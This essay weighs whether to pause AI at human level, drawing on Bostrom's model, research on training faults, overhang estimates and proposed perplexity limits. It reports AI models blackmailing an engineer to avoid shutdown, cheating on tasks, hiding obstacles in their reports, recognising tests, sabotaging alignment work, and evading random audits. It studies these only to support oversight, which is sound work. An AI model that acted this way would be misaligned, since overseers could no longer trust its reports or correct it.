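The effect is small because most of the safety gains in his model come in a burst soon after AGI exists, which he calls the safety windfall. A short pause is therefore often worthwhile even when waiting is very dangerous. He adds that a larger rise in deaths would have a larger effect, and he still sees the danger from near-AGI systems as a reason to keep pauses short.

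The 0.5% misuse risk shortens the best wait in his simpler timing formula, which has no windfall. With the actual death rate, a 20% starting risk and safety work that halves that starting risk each year, the best wait falls from 4.3 years to 3.6 if superintelligence would remove the danger of misuse, or to 3.9 if it would only halve it. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, it falls from 20 years to about 15 or 17, respectively.

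## Comparing alignment research with and without more capable models

How long a slowdown should last depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. In the running example, five years at human level halve the risk, a reduction of about 13% a year. Over the same five years, a 20% risk would fall to 0.6% if it dropped by 50% a year, but only to 15.5% if it dropped by 5% a year.

Some critics think a slowdown would also slow alignment research, because researchers learn most about alignment from the most capable models. People who opposed a pause in 2023 argued that researchers need feedback from real systems. Decker argues that engineers can only fix faults as they appear, which would make a separate period of research meaningless. Bostrom similarly expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the system they worry about in front of them, but his argument supports stopping at human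 level.

### Feedback from real systems

In 2023 some researchers and campaigners wanted to halt AI at about the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Opponents replied that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time. Researchers have to watch how a model behaves, correct it and see whether the correction worked. A pause would have left them doing this with a model that already behaved fairly well. Opponents also pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. Little of that theory fitted the language models that came later.

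Decker makes a similar point about the 2000s. Writers on the forum LessWrong saw that an AI might do things people didn't want, but they pictured a program that someone would write line by line rather than a system that learns from data.

More recently, research into models' internal workings had the same trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers in 2023 found combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for single ideas, such as God, in a tiny model with 512 neurons. Over the next two years, methods that had worked on such simplified models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different results.

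The opponents of stopping in 2023 were probably right that more capable models would help alignment research. Some of the faults that worry people most today, such as sabotage by models working on their own, rarely arose when models mostly answered questions in a chat window.

A slowdown at human level would give researchers much better material, because they would be studying AI about as capable as themselves, which can plan, use tools and often tell when someone is testing it. One of Decker's readers says that under Plan A, researchers would work with real systems, as subjects and as assistants, and developers would later train superintelligence with the same techniques.

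Researchers limited to human-level systems couldn't study faults that first appear in more capable ones. Suppose five years of work would remove 80% of the danger that is visible at human level and none of the danger that isn't. If racing ahead carries a 20% risk and the slowdown has a downside of 9 percentage points, the slowdown is worthwhile only if more than 56% of the danger is visible at human level. It yields a net gain of 3 points if three-quarters of the danger is visible and a net loss of 5 if only one-quarter is. Nobody knows the true share. Building more capable systems would reveal the hidden faults sooner, but people might no longer be able to correct those systems.

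### Planes and captives

Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why planes crash. When metal fatigue made engines fail, for example, regulators required inspections. Engineers also test planes in advance, build in backups and monitor for warning signs. If somebody invented a flying saucer, engineers would use the same methods on it, and theorising about saucer crashes beforehand would have been pointless. Decker thinks the same will be true of AI, and that alignment research is really capability research, because the same techniques make a model more useful and better behaved.

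This argument has some merit, since training on human feedback did make models both more useful and better behaved. But aviation is an awkward example for opponents of stopping, because regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for about 20 months after two crashes while engineers fixed it. Investigators can also study a plane crash afterward, but they might not survive a catastrophe involving superintelligence.

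Scott Alexander replies to Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether the method would work on Decker himself. He imagines Decker as a slave in Hell. The demons who own him are very slow, and even the cleverest are barely smarter than he is, but he has no hope of fighting them. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he eventually stops doing both. Then he learns that the roughly ten thousand demons plan to make ten million copies of him and his friends and give the copies enormous strength. He asks how they will prevent a revolt. They tell him that beating has worked so far and that they will deal with new problems when they come up. One of them beats him for raising the subject and assumes this has cured him of wanting to revolt.

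The joke's serious point is that punishment can keep a weak captive obedient without showing what he would do if he were strong.

Decker could object that AI isn't a person and, like a plane, has only random faults. Alexander answers that no fleet of planes has done anything like the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of AI agents that had already been through ordinary alignment training joined in an attack on another company.

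Decker could also say that training changes what an AI wants, whereas beating a man doesn't change what he wants. Alexander thinks nobody knows whether training does this. A child whose parents punish him for stealing biscuits may come to see that stealing is wrong, or he may just learn to fear his parents or avoid getting caught. AI companies reward models for passing tests, including some impossible ones, and penalise cheating when they notice it, so an obvious lesson for a model to draw is to avoid getting caught.

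He concedes in a footnote that, according to a small but growing body of research, bad habits from this sort of training don't immediately spread to other situations. He calls that great news and places AI somewhere between planes and people.

Alexander's reply is convincing against relying on patches alone, but it also raises a problem for a slowdown. If the demons can learn little from a weak captive's obedience, they would learn little more from ten years of it. Similarly, years of good behaviour from human-level AI would be weak evidence about superintelligence. A slowdown would help only if researchers used the time to get another kind of evidence, for example by learning to read a model's goals from its internal workings or to design a system whose good behaviour they can explain. Plan A aims at both, though nobody knows whether either is possible.

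### Bostrom's safety windfall

Bostrom also thinks researchers learn most from the real system. In his model, Phase 1 is the time before anyone has AGI. Researchers then have only weaker systems to study and don't know which design will matter, so safety progress is moderate. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. He divides it into four parts:

- Phase 2a lasts weeks or months and brings very rapid progress. Researchers can look for failures in the actual system while raising its abilities slowly, and they can build their oversight around it.
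- Phase 2b lasts about a year. The easiest problems are gone, but progress is still fast because researchers have the system to work on and advanced AI to help them.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress back to roughly the pace of Phase 1.
- Phase 2d has no end. Progress is very slow and consists of fundamental research or new kinds of AI.

The early burst is the safety windfall. Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years across a wide range of assumptions. The next table shows why, using invented rates and a 20% risk when AGI arrives.

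| Phase | Length | Safety progress per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 90% | 11.2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 50% | 5.6% |
| 2c | 5 years | 10% | 3.3% |
| 2d | no end | 1% | falls very slowly |

Bostrom's rule for the best wait is to launch once the risk falls below a level that depends on how fast safety work is going. With the actual death rate, that level is about 1% in Phase 2b and 6.1% in Phase 2c. The risk at the end of Phase 2b is 5.6%, which is below the Phase 2c level, so the pause should end then, after 15 months. If the risk had started at 50%, it would still be 14.1% at the end of Phase 2b. The pause would still end then with the higher death rate Bostrom uses, but with the actual rate it would last until the end of Phase 2c, more than six years in.

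In the 20% case, the 15-month pause removes 14.4 points of risk, and the lives lost while waiting are equivalent to about 1 point, so a company that continued straight past human level would lose more than it gained. The windfall therefore supports reaching human level and then pausing, but it counts against stopping earlier. For some settings, Bostrom's model even favours speeding up Phase 1 so that the burst comes sooner.

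A critic of stopping at human level could answer that if people fear superintelligence, human-level AI isn't the system researchers need to study. Bostrom's paper deliberately avoids a precise distinction between AGI and superintelligence. If the two differ a lot, research during a pause at human level is still Phase 1 research, done before the relevant system exists, and the main burst of safety progress comes later.

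This is a good objection, but it supports more stops rather than none. Suppose the 20% risk comes from four equal steps between human level and superintelligence, and each step brings a new system to study. Stopping for three months at each step, with progress at the pace of Phase 2a, would reduce the total risk to 11.7%. The four stops would take a year, and the lives lost in that time would be equivalent to 0.76 percentage points of risk. Amodei has proposed a similar pattern, with waits of 60 to 90 days between models.

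Kokotajlo, who supports a long slowdown, thinks a few months would be far too short because he expects the most important research to come last, once large numbers of trustworthy AIs can do it. The table compares three ways safety work might go, again starting from a 20% risk. The gains are in points, after subtracting the lives lost to delay but no other harms.

| How safety progress comes | Gain from 15 months | Gain from five years |
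|---|---|---|
| Early burst, at the rates in the previous table | 13.4 | 12.4 |
| Steady progress that halves the risk in five years | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Nothing for four years, then a breakthrough that cuts the risk to 5% | −1.0 | 11.2 |

A five-year slowdown gains slightly less than a 15-month pause if the burst comes, and much more if it doesn't. Cheating and misuse would favour the shorter pause. If they add 4 points over five years and 1 point over 15 months, the five-year slowdown falls 4 points behind in the first row but stays ahead in the other two. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst but no data, so it would be risky to promise in advance that a pause will end after 15 months.

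### What older models can still teach

Some of the best evidence on whether researchers need stronger models comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company found that its Claude 4 models, then its best, sometimes seriously misbehaved in tests with fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a fix.

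Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail tests, so neither could have been trained on descriptions of them. A newer model might have been, which would make it a worse subject for this research.

Kutasov and colleagues thought the cause was a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. In their view, a model working on its own with tools reverted to behavior it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. In one test, Sonnet 4 did behave better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

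Researchers gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
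| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising. In those examples a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they look much less like the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader check of its behaviour, while training on situations like the tests improved test scores but did little for behaviour elsewhere.

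In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Haiku-type model, the benefits of such documents survived later training by trial and error. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that early training on documents can change what a model learns from later training. They gave two models identical alignment training, but the models developed different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

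Researchers made this progress without a more capable model. It also carried over to stronger models, since Anthropic has used these methods on every model released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements. But researchers found the fault because Claude 4 was new and could act on its own. They seem to need new models to discover some faults, though older models are often good enough for developing the repair. At human level, they would have plenty of known faults to repair before they ran short of new ones.

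Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the methods will keep working on much more capable models, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also call aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

Their results with narrow training weaken the case for Decker's method, since a patch that works only in the situation where engineers applied it won't protect anyone in a different one. They also suggest that progress at human level could be slow. Still, researchers can study poor generalisation in the models they already have, and it would be strange to move on to more dangerous models before understanding it.

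Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, had a success in October 2026. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, which makes the models easier to understand than researchers had thought. Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment.

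Part of Cammarata's evidence came from Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that was far behind the frontier by the time of that work. Researchers did need larger models than the tiny ones of 2023, which had given misleading results, but they didn't need the most capable ones.

### Do more capable models cheat less?

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios each and published a comparison of how often they cheat on their tasks. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, models often learn to cheat in training, and Gray Swan sees this as a possible source of much larger problems.

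| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two strongest models are near the top of the ranking, which could support the view that alignment improves with capability. But the models are also grouped by developer, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking the first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's two models have the same rate, although Fable 5.2 is more capable. Google made the model that cheated most, but two of its other models were the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in web pages or documents, so a company can evidently be good at one kind of safety and poor at another.

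In July, AISI had found no clear link between cheating and capability. It gave models hacking tasks with set limits and counted how often they tried to exceed those limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains its model, including the alignment training, and "not just raw capability". CyberScoop points out that even at a constant rate, cheating could become a bigger problem as models get better at it.

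*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as pretty well aligned and names Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early 2024, as a favourite.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may also understate how often it cheats. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own report that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If it recognised nine out of ten of Gray Swan's scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, its cheating rate in the rest would be 8%. Test recognition has skewed results on other tests before. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment, and Anthropic's researchers then worked out that it had simply become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

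If training methods matter more than capability, developers could keep reducing cheating without increasing capability, but they would need permission to train new versions. Plan A allows that below its ceiling, while a rule against all new training runs would limit them to adjusting existing models.

A slowdown needn't end the competition that, a critic might say, makes companies work on safety. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that publishing the scores will start a "race to the top" on safety. If a slowdown meant that no company could offer its customers a more capable model, offering a more honest one would be among the few ways left to attract them.

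### Would companies use human-level AI for alignment?

Bostrom and Kokotajlo expect AI to do much of the alignment research during a pause. AI already helps with this research. In Kutasov's experiments, Claude wrote the advice examples and then revised its own answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19% instead of 1%.

But a slowdown doesn't by itself make anyone use AI for alignment. A company with a million expert-level AIs could rent them to banks and drug developers for a great deal of money, and it would give up some of that income for each one it assigned to alignment. Companies at the capability ceiling would have less reason to do capability research than they do today, since they couldn't release the results, though they might want to prepare for a higher ceiling.

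The share of a company's AIs that work on alignment could matter as much as the length of the slowdown. Suppose that safety work halves the remaining risk each year when 5% of the AIs do it, and that progress rises with the square root of the amount of work, as in Cotra's simple model of AI research. Raising the share to 20% would double the pace, so a year of work would reduce a 20% risk to 5% instead of 10%. At the old share, that would take two years. If the company cut the share to 1.25%, the risk after a year would still be 14%. An agreement that fixed a minimum share for safety might therefore reduce risk more than one that added another year.

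Companies could assign the same AIs to alignment without slowing down, as critics can point out. If AI made all research ten times faster, researchers could do two and a half years' worth of alignment work in three months. But capabilities would advance just as much in that time, and the parts of alignment research that depend on people wouldn't speed up at all. Of these options, only slowing capability progress while alignment research continues at full speed would let the research catch up.

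A harder objection is that superintelligence would be a far better alignment researcher than human-level AI. It might solve in a week what a million expert-level AIs couldn't solve in years. But people would have to trust its answer before they knew whether it was aligned, because experts can check an AI's work only up to roughly human level.

### Checking what the AIs produce

Even if people can check any one piece of research, AIs could produce far more than people have time to read. AIs may also describe their work too favourably. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Asking models directly isn't a reliable solution. In AISI's study, models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and in less than half of cases they said that what they had done was wrong.

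Even an honest AI could go wrong if people gave it a poor target. If someone asked it to reduce a model's rate of blackmail in Anthropic's tests, the quickest way would be to train the model on situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved the scores without making the model behave much better elsewhere. To notice this, people would have to keep some tests that the AI doing the research had never seen.

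A misaligned AI might deliberately hold back on alignment research, since successful research could lead people to change its goals. Anthropic has published a method for testing safeguards against AIs that do this. Much alignment research has no clear right answer, so deliberately poor work is hard to tell from an honest failure.

Decker suggests having AIs check other AIs. He compares this to a dictatorship that can see its citizens' real motives, which he would expect to last. One of his readers replied that nobody can yet read an AI's motives reliably, and that the checkers would be weaker than the AIs they check. A slowdown would remove the second problem. As long as capability keeps rising, the newest system is always stronger than any that people have had time to trust, but after a few years at the same level, the checkers could be as capable as the AIs they check. *Evidence & Trends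 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that newer models are becoming harder to oversee, which is another reason to do this work before building more capable ones.

People could also check a sample. Suppose AIs write 400,000 alignment papers a year, and human experts have time to check 50,000 chosen at random and recognise half of the sabotaged papers they read. If AIs had sabotaged 1% of all the papers, the sample would include about 500 of them and the experts would find about 250, more than enough to show that something was wrong. But if the AIs had sabotaged just four papers, the experts would have a 77% chance of missing them all. Random checks are therefore good at catching an AI that often does bad work, but they would probably miss one that sabotages only the few results that matter most. To catch that,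 the experts would have to identify the papers on which the design of the next system depends and check all of those themselves.

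## Checking what builds up during a slowdown and how it ends

Even if researchers use a slowdown well, a lot depends on how it ends. Chip production and algorithm research may continue while a rule limits training, and companies could use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once when the rule ends. Researchers call this unused stock an overhang. Critics argue that an overhang would cause the sudden jump in capability that supporters of a slowdown want to avoid.

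### How large the jump would be

Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make the same computing power go about three times as far each year. If computing power grows fourfold, the effective computing power available to train a model grows 12-fold a year. After a two-year halt in training, companies could start again with 144 (12 × 12) times as much as before.

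A 144-fold jump in computing power is a smaller advance in capability than it sounds, because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. At twelvefold a year, the jump equals two years of ordinary progress, so it brings AI roughly to where it would have been without the halt. But it skips the stages in between, which leaves fewer chances to correct problems. Developers who need three months for each repair get eight rounds of correction in two ordinary years, but only one if all the progress arrives in a single model. However, the halt also gives researchers two extra years to study the old model.

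The jump shrinks if other things slow down too. The last column of the table gives the jump in months of ordinary progress, calculated as 12 × ln(jump)/ln(12). The slower growth rates are invented.

| During a two-year halt in training | Computing power per year | Algorithms per year | Jump at the end | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else slows | ×4 | ×3 | 144-fold | 24 months |
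| Investment in chips falls | ×2 | ×3 | 36-fold | 17 months |
| Research on algorithms stops | ×4 | ×1 | 16-fold | 13 months |
| Chip supply stops growing | ×1 | ×3 | 9-fold | 11 months |
| Chip supply stops growing and research slows | ×1 | ×1.5 | 2.25-fold | 4 months |

Investment might well fall if AI stopped today. From 2006 to 2021, computing power per dollar grew by only about 32% a year, so most of the fourfold growth must come from companies spending more and training for longer. A company that can't sell a better model has less reason to do either. But during a slowdown at human level, customers would pay a great deal to run billions of expert-level AIs. Companies would keep buying chips to run them, and could switch those chips to training as soon as the limit ended.

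Algorithmic progress is harder to hold back. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI-driven research could lead to a rapid series of basic advances in training as soon as 2027. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the jump after two years would be 100-fold, even with no new chips. A ban on large experiments would slow this progress, since many ideas can be shown to work only at scale, but expert-level AIs could still work on theory.

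If Plan A's deal collapsed, the two countries could destroy the chips built since signing, but not what they had learned. If algorithms improved threefold a year, five years at the ceiling would leave a 243-fold algorithmic gain.

Outsiders could anticipate some of this if companies published the right figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If a growing share of that computing power went to research on better training during a slowdown, that would be a sign that an overhang was forming.

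A fairly small effect on risk could decide whether the slowdown was worthwhile. In the running example, five years at human level cut a 20% risk to 10%, and the slowdown had a net benefit of only 1 point. A jump at the end that raised the remaining risk from 10% to 11% would cancel that benefit, and one that raised it to 15% would result in a net harm of 4 points.

### Lifting the limit in steps

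Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. If chips and algorithms stood still in the meantime, eight quarterly steps of 1.86-fold each would use up a 144-fold overhang in two years, which is the ordinary pace of progress. But if they kept improving twelvefold a year, the same steps would leave the overhang at 144-fold, and anyone who broke the agreement could use all of it at once. Clearing the overhang in two years would then require progress at twice the ordinary pace. A gradual exit therefore works best if governments also restrain chip supply or research until the exit is complete.

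Another option is to limit the capability of trained models rather than inputs such as computing power, as OpenAI's proposal of 30 November does. A company with 144 times the computing power would then have to stop at the same level of capability as everyone else.

### Limits based on perplexity

According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), passing the first of OpenAI's successive limits should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI would set the limits using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests.

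A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To score it, developers take the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next and average their logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, comes later.

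In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores and argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. The table gives some of the scores, with perplexity calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
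| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects important new abilities in the last row but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good reason for a general limit, because a ban on particular abilities can't cover one that nobody has thought of. It also means that whatever number companies choose for the limit will be partly a guess.

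According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki suggests that companies hold at a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. For example, companies whose models score 0.76 might agree to go no lower than 0.70 until they reach it. They would still have to stop at the next limit, however much computing power they had saved up by then.

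InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves out who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's scores, because the company measured them on its own private code.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

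The main limitation of loss as a measure is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

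A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but allowed o3, which scored 22 points more. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

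Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning, or it could test its model on text that the model predicts badly. Companies use different data and split text into tokens differently, so a rival would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

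The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can directly teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan adds that Anthropic's larger pretrained models do better on its automated misalignment checks, with the rating falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). If larger models do behave better, the limit would hold companies back from the safer way of improving AI. But this evidence is weak because, as Kaplan concedes, models have also become better at recognising tests.

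These objections are decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. Companies could use two limits and stop at whichever they reached first. For example, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, and a capability limit of 145 would have stopped o3.

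Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors inside companies. Companies would also wait before using a new model to build the next one. This covers more than perplexity does, but much of it relies on testing models that may detect they are being tested. Perplexity, which measures raw prediction, is probably harder for a model to fake, so it is worth keeping as one measure among several.

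Either approach looks better than a limit on computing power alone. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A rule that applied only above that level would not have covered them.

### How the politics could go wrong

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire, several of them political. A pause that comes too early might achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help. He worries that ignored warnings could do similar damage if no catastrophe follows. The calls for a pause in 2023 were a mild test of this. Companies ignored them, no catastrophe happened, and three years later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing limits of their own. A pause that achieved nothing might do more damage than ignored warnings, since people would have given something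 up for it.

The clearest sign that a pause came too early would be that it ended and no one could name a fault researchers had found or fixed during it. To avoid this, governments could start the pause when AI systems reach a measured level of ability, instead of on a set date, and say beforehand what work the pause is for. People who disagree about how close the danger is could still all support a pause that begins only when a test shows the danger has arrived.

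An exemption for national security would move work from companies to the military. Bostrom expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, possibly less competent alignment work, and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Even if the work were secret, outsiders might notice leading researchers who stop publishing and join defence contractors, or large orders for chips and electricity with no commercial customer. The obvious remedy is to apply the same limit and inspections to military data centres, but governments would resist this more than almost any other term. If they refused, a looser limit for everyone might be safer than a strict one for civilians only, because researchers would have less reason to move to military work.

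Enforcement could also give governments dangerous powers. The fewer chips it takes to train a forbidden model, the more intrusive enforcement has to be. If training one takes 100,000 of today's best chips, inspectors can watch the few sites that have that many without troubling anyone else. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the same model needs about 11,000 chips after two years, about 400 after five and two after ten. Threefold progress may not last that long, but better chips would lower the numbers further. In the extreme case Bostrom mentions, people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody could enforce a limit.

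The longer a slowdown lasts, the more an effective inspection system resembles mass surveillance. Warning signs would include officials asking to inspect ever smaller computers or using inspection records against political opponents. A treaty could guard against this by fixing the smallest site that inspectors may enter, drawing inspectors from several rival governments, and letting their powers lapse unless legislatures renew them. With a minimum of 1,000 chips, the slowdown in this example would hold for a little over four years, after which someone could train the forbidden model at a site too small to inspect. Plan A needs to last more than twice as long, so it would have to slow the spread of better algorithms. However, it has companies publish how they train their best models.

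### When a short pause doesn't end

Bostrom also worries that a short pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Each time a launch date arrives, the people in charge think "not today". This could happen even if each of them reasoned consistently. If decision-makers are always healthy people with decades left to live, they will always have a personal reason to wait, and by the time they are old, others will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

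By Bostrom's count of existing lives, never building superintelligence is 97% as bad as extinction, or 44% as bad if people discount later years at 3%. A 5% chance that a slowdown becomes permanent would therefore add 2 to 5 points to its downside, which is large compared with the 9 points in the running example. But few bans are permanent. If a later government repealed the ban after twenty years, the delay would be about 15% as bad as extinction, and a 5% chance of that delay would add less than 1 point.

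A pause may be turning into a ban if officials postpone its end date without citing a new test result, or tighten a standard after companies have met it. A pause could instead expire automatically unless governments published evidence for renewing it, but it might then expire with the danger unsolved. It would be safer for each expiry to raise the limit by one step rather than remove it, which would also release the overhang gradually.

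OpenAI's proposal does better here than an open-ended moratorium, since companies would know what they had to achieve. But if nobody found a method to replace reading models' reasoning, the first limit would never be lifted. OpenAI seems prepared for that, because its chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

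Some of the other dangers on Bostrom's list come from campaigning for a pause rather than from the pause itself. For example, activists could turn violent, or AI companies could band together and play down the risks. These are reasons to campaign carefully, but they matter less once governments and companies have agreed to slow down. Bostrom also notes that even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety research.

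### A stricter standard for slowing down

A long list of possible failures can make any policy look hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that people who worry about AI judge slowing it down far more harshly than technical alignment. They accept that alignment is extremely hard and work harder on it, but they dismiss a slowdown when it turns out to be hard. Grace doesn't find it obvious that coordinating many people is harder than designing a safe machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone builds an unsafe one.

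Grace adds that slowing a technology for reasons of safety or ethics is common. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on lasting rules. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although these might give a country an advantage and no treaty bans them worldwide. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

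These cases show that restraint is possible, but it was easier in them than it would be with AI. Nobody expected to lose a war within a few years because a rival was first to clone people, but states that did fear losing a war built nuclear weapons. One of Grace's examples also supports Bostrom's worry about pauses that don't end. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

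Opponents of a pause have replied that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to stop a technology, since governments leave most technologies alone. That is reasonable for ordinary products, but less so when the alternative is to build superintelligence at full speed, which also needs many things to go right. If a slowdown has to avoid five independent failures, each with a 20% chance, it has a 33% chance of avoiding them all. Critics who count this against a slowdown should do the same calculation for racing ahead, including the chances that alignment methods still work above human level, that developers notice in time if they don't, and that a company in a close race would stop to fix the problem.

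Grace also suspects that people tend to treat any force as either unlimited or zero, so a slowdown that can't last forever seems worthless. The overhang objection can involve this mistake. It depends on catch-up cancelling the whole delay, which would happen only if nothing but training slowed down. If chip supply stopped growing and research on algorithms also slowed, as in the last row of the first table, a two-year halt would end with a jump that made up four months of the delay, leaving twenty months.
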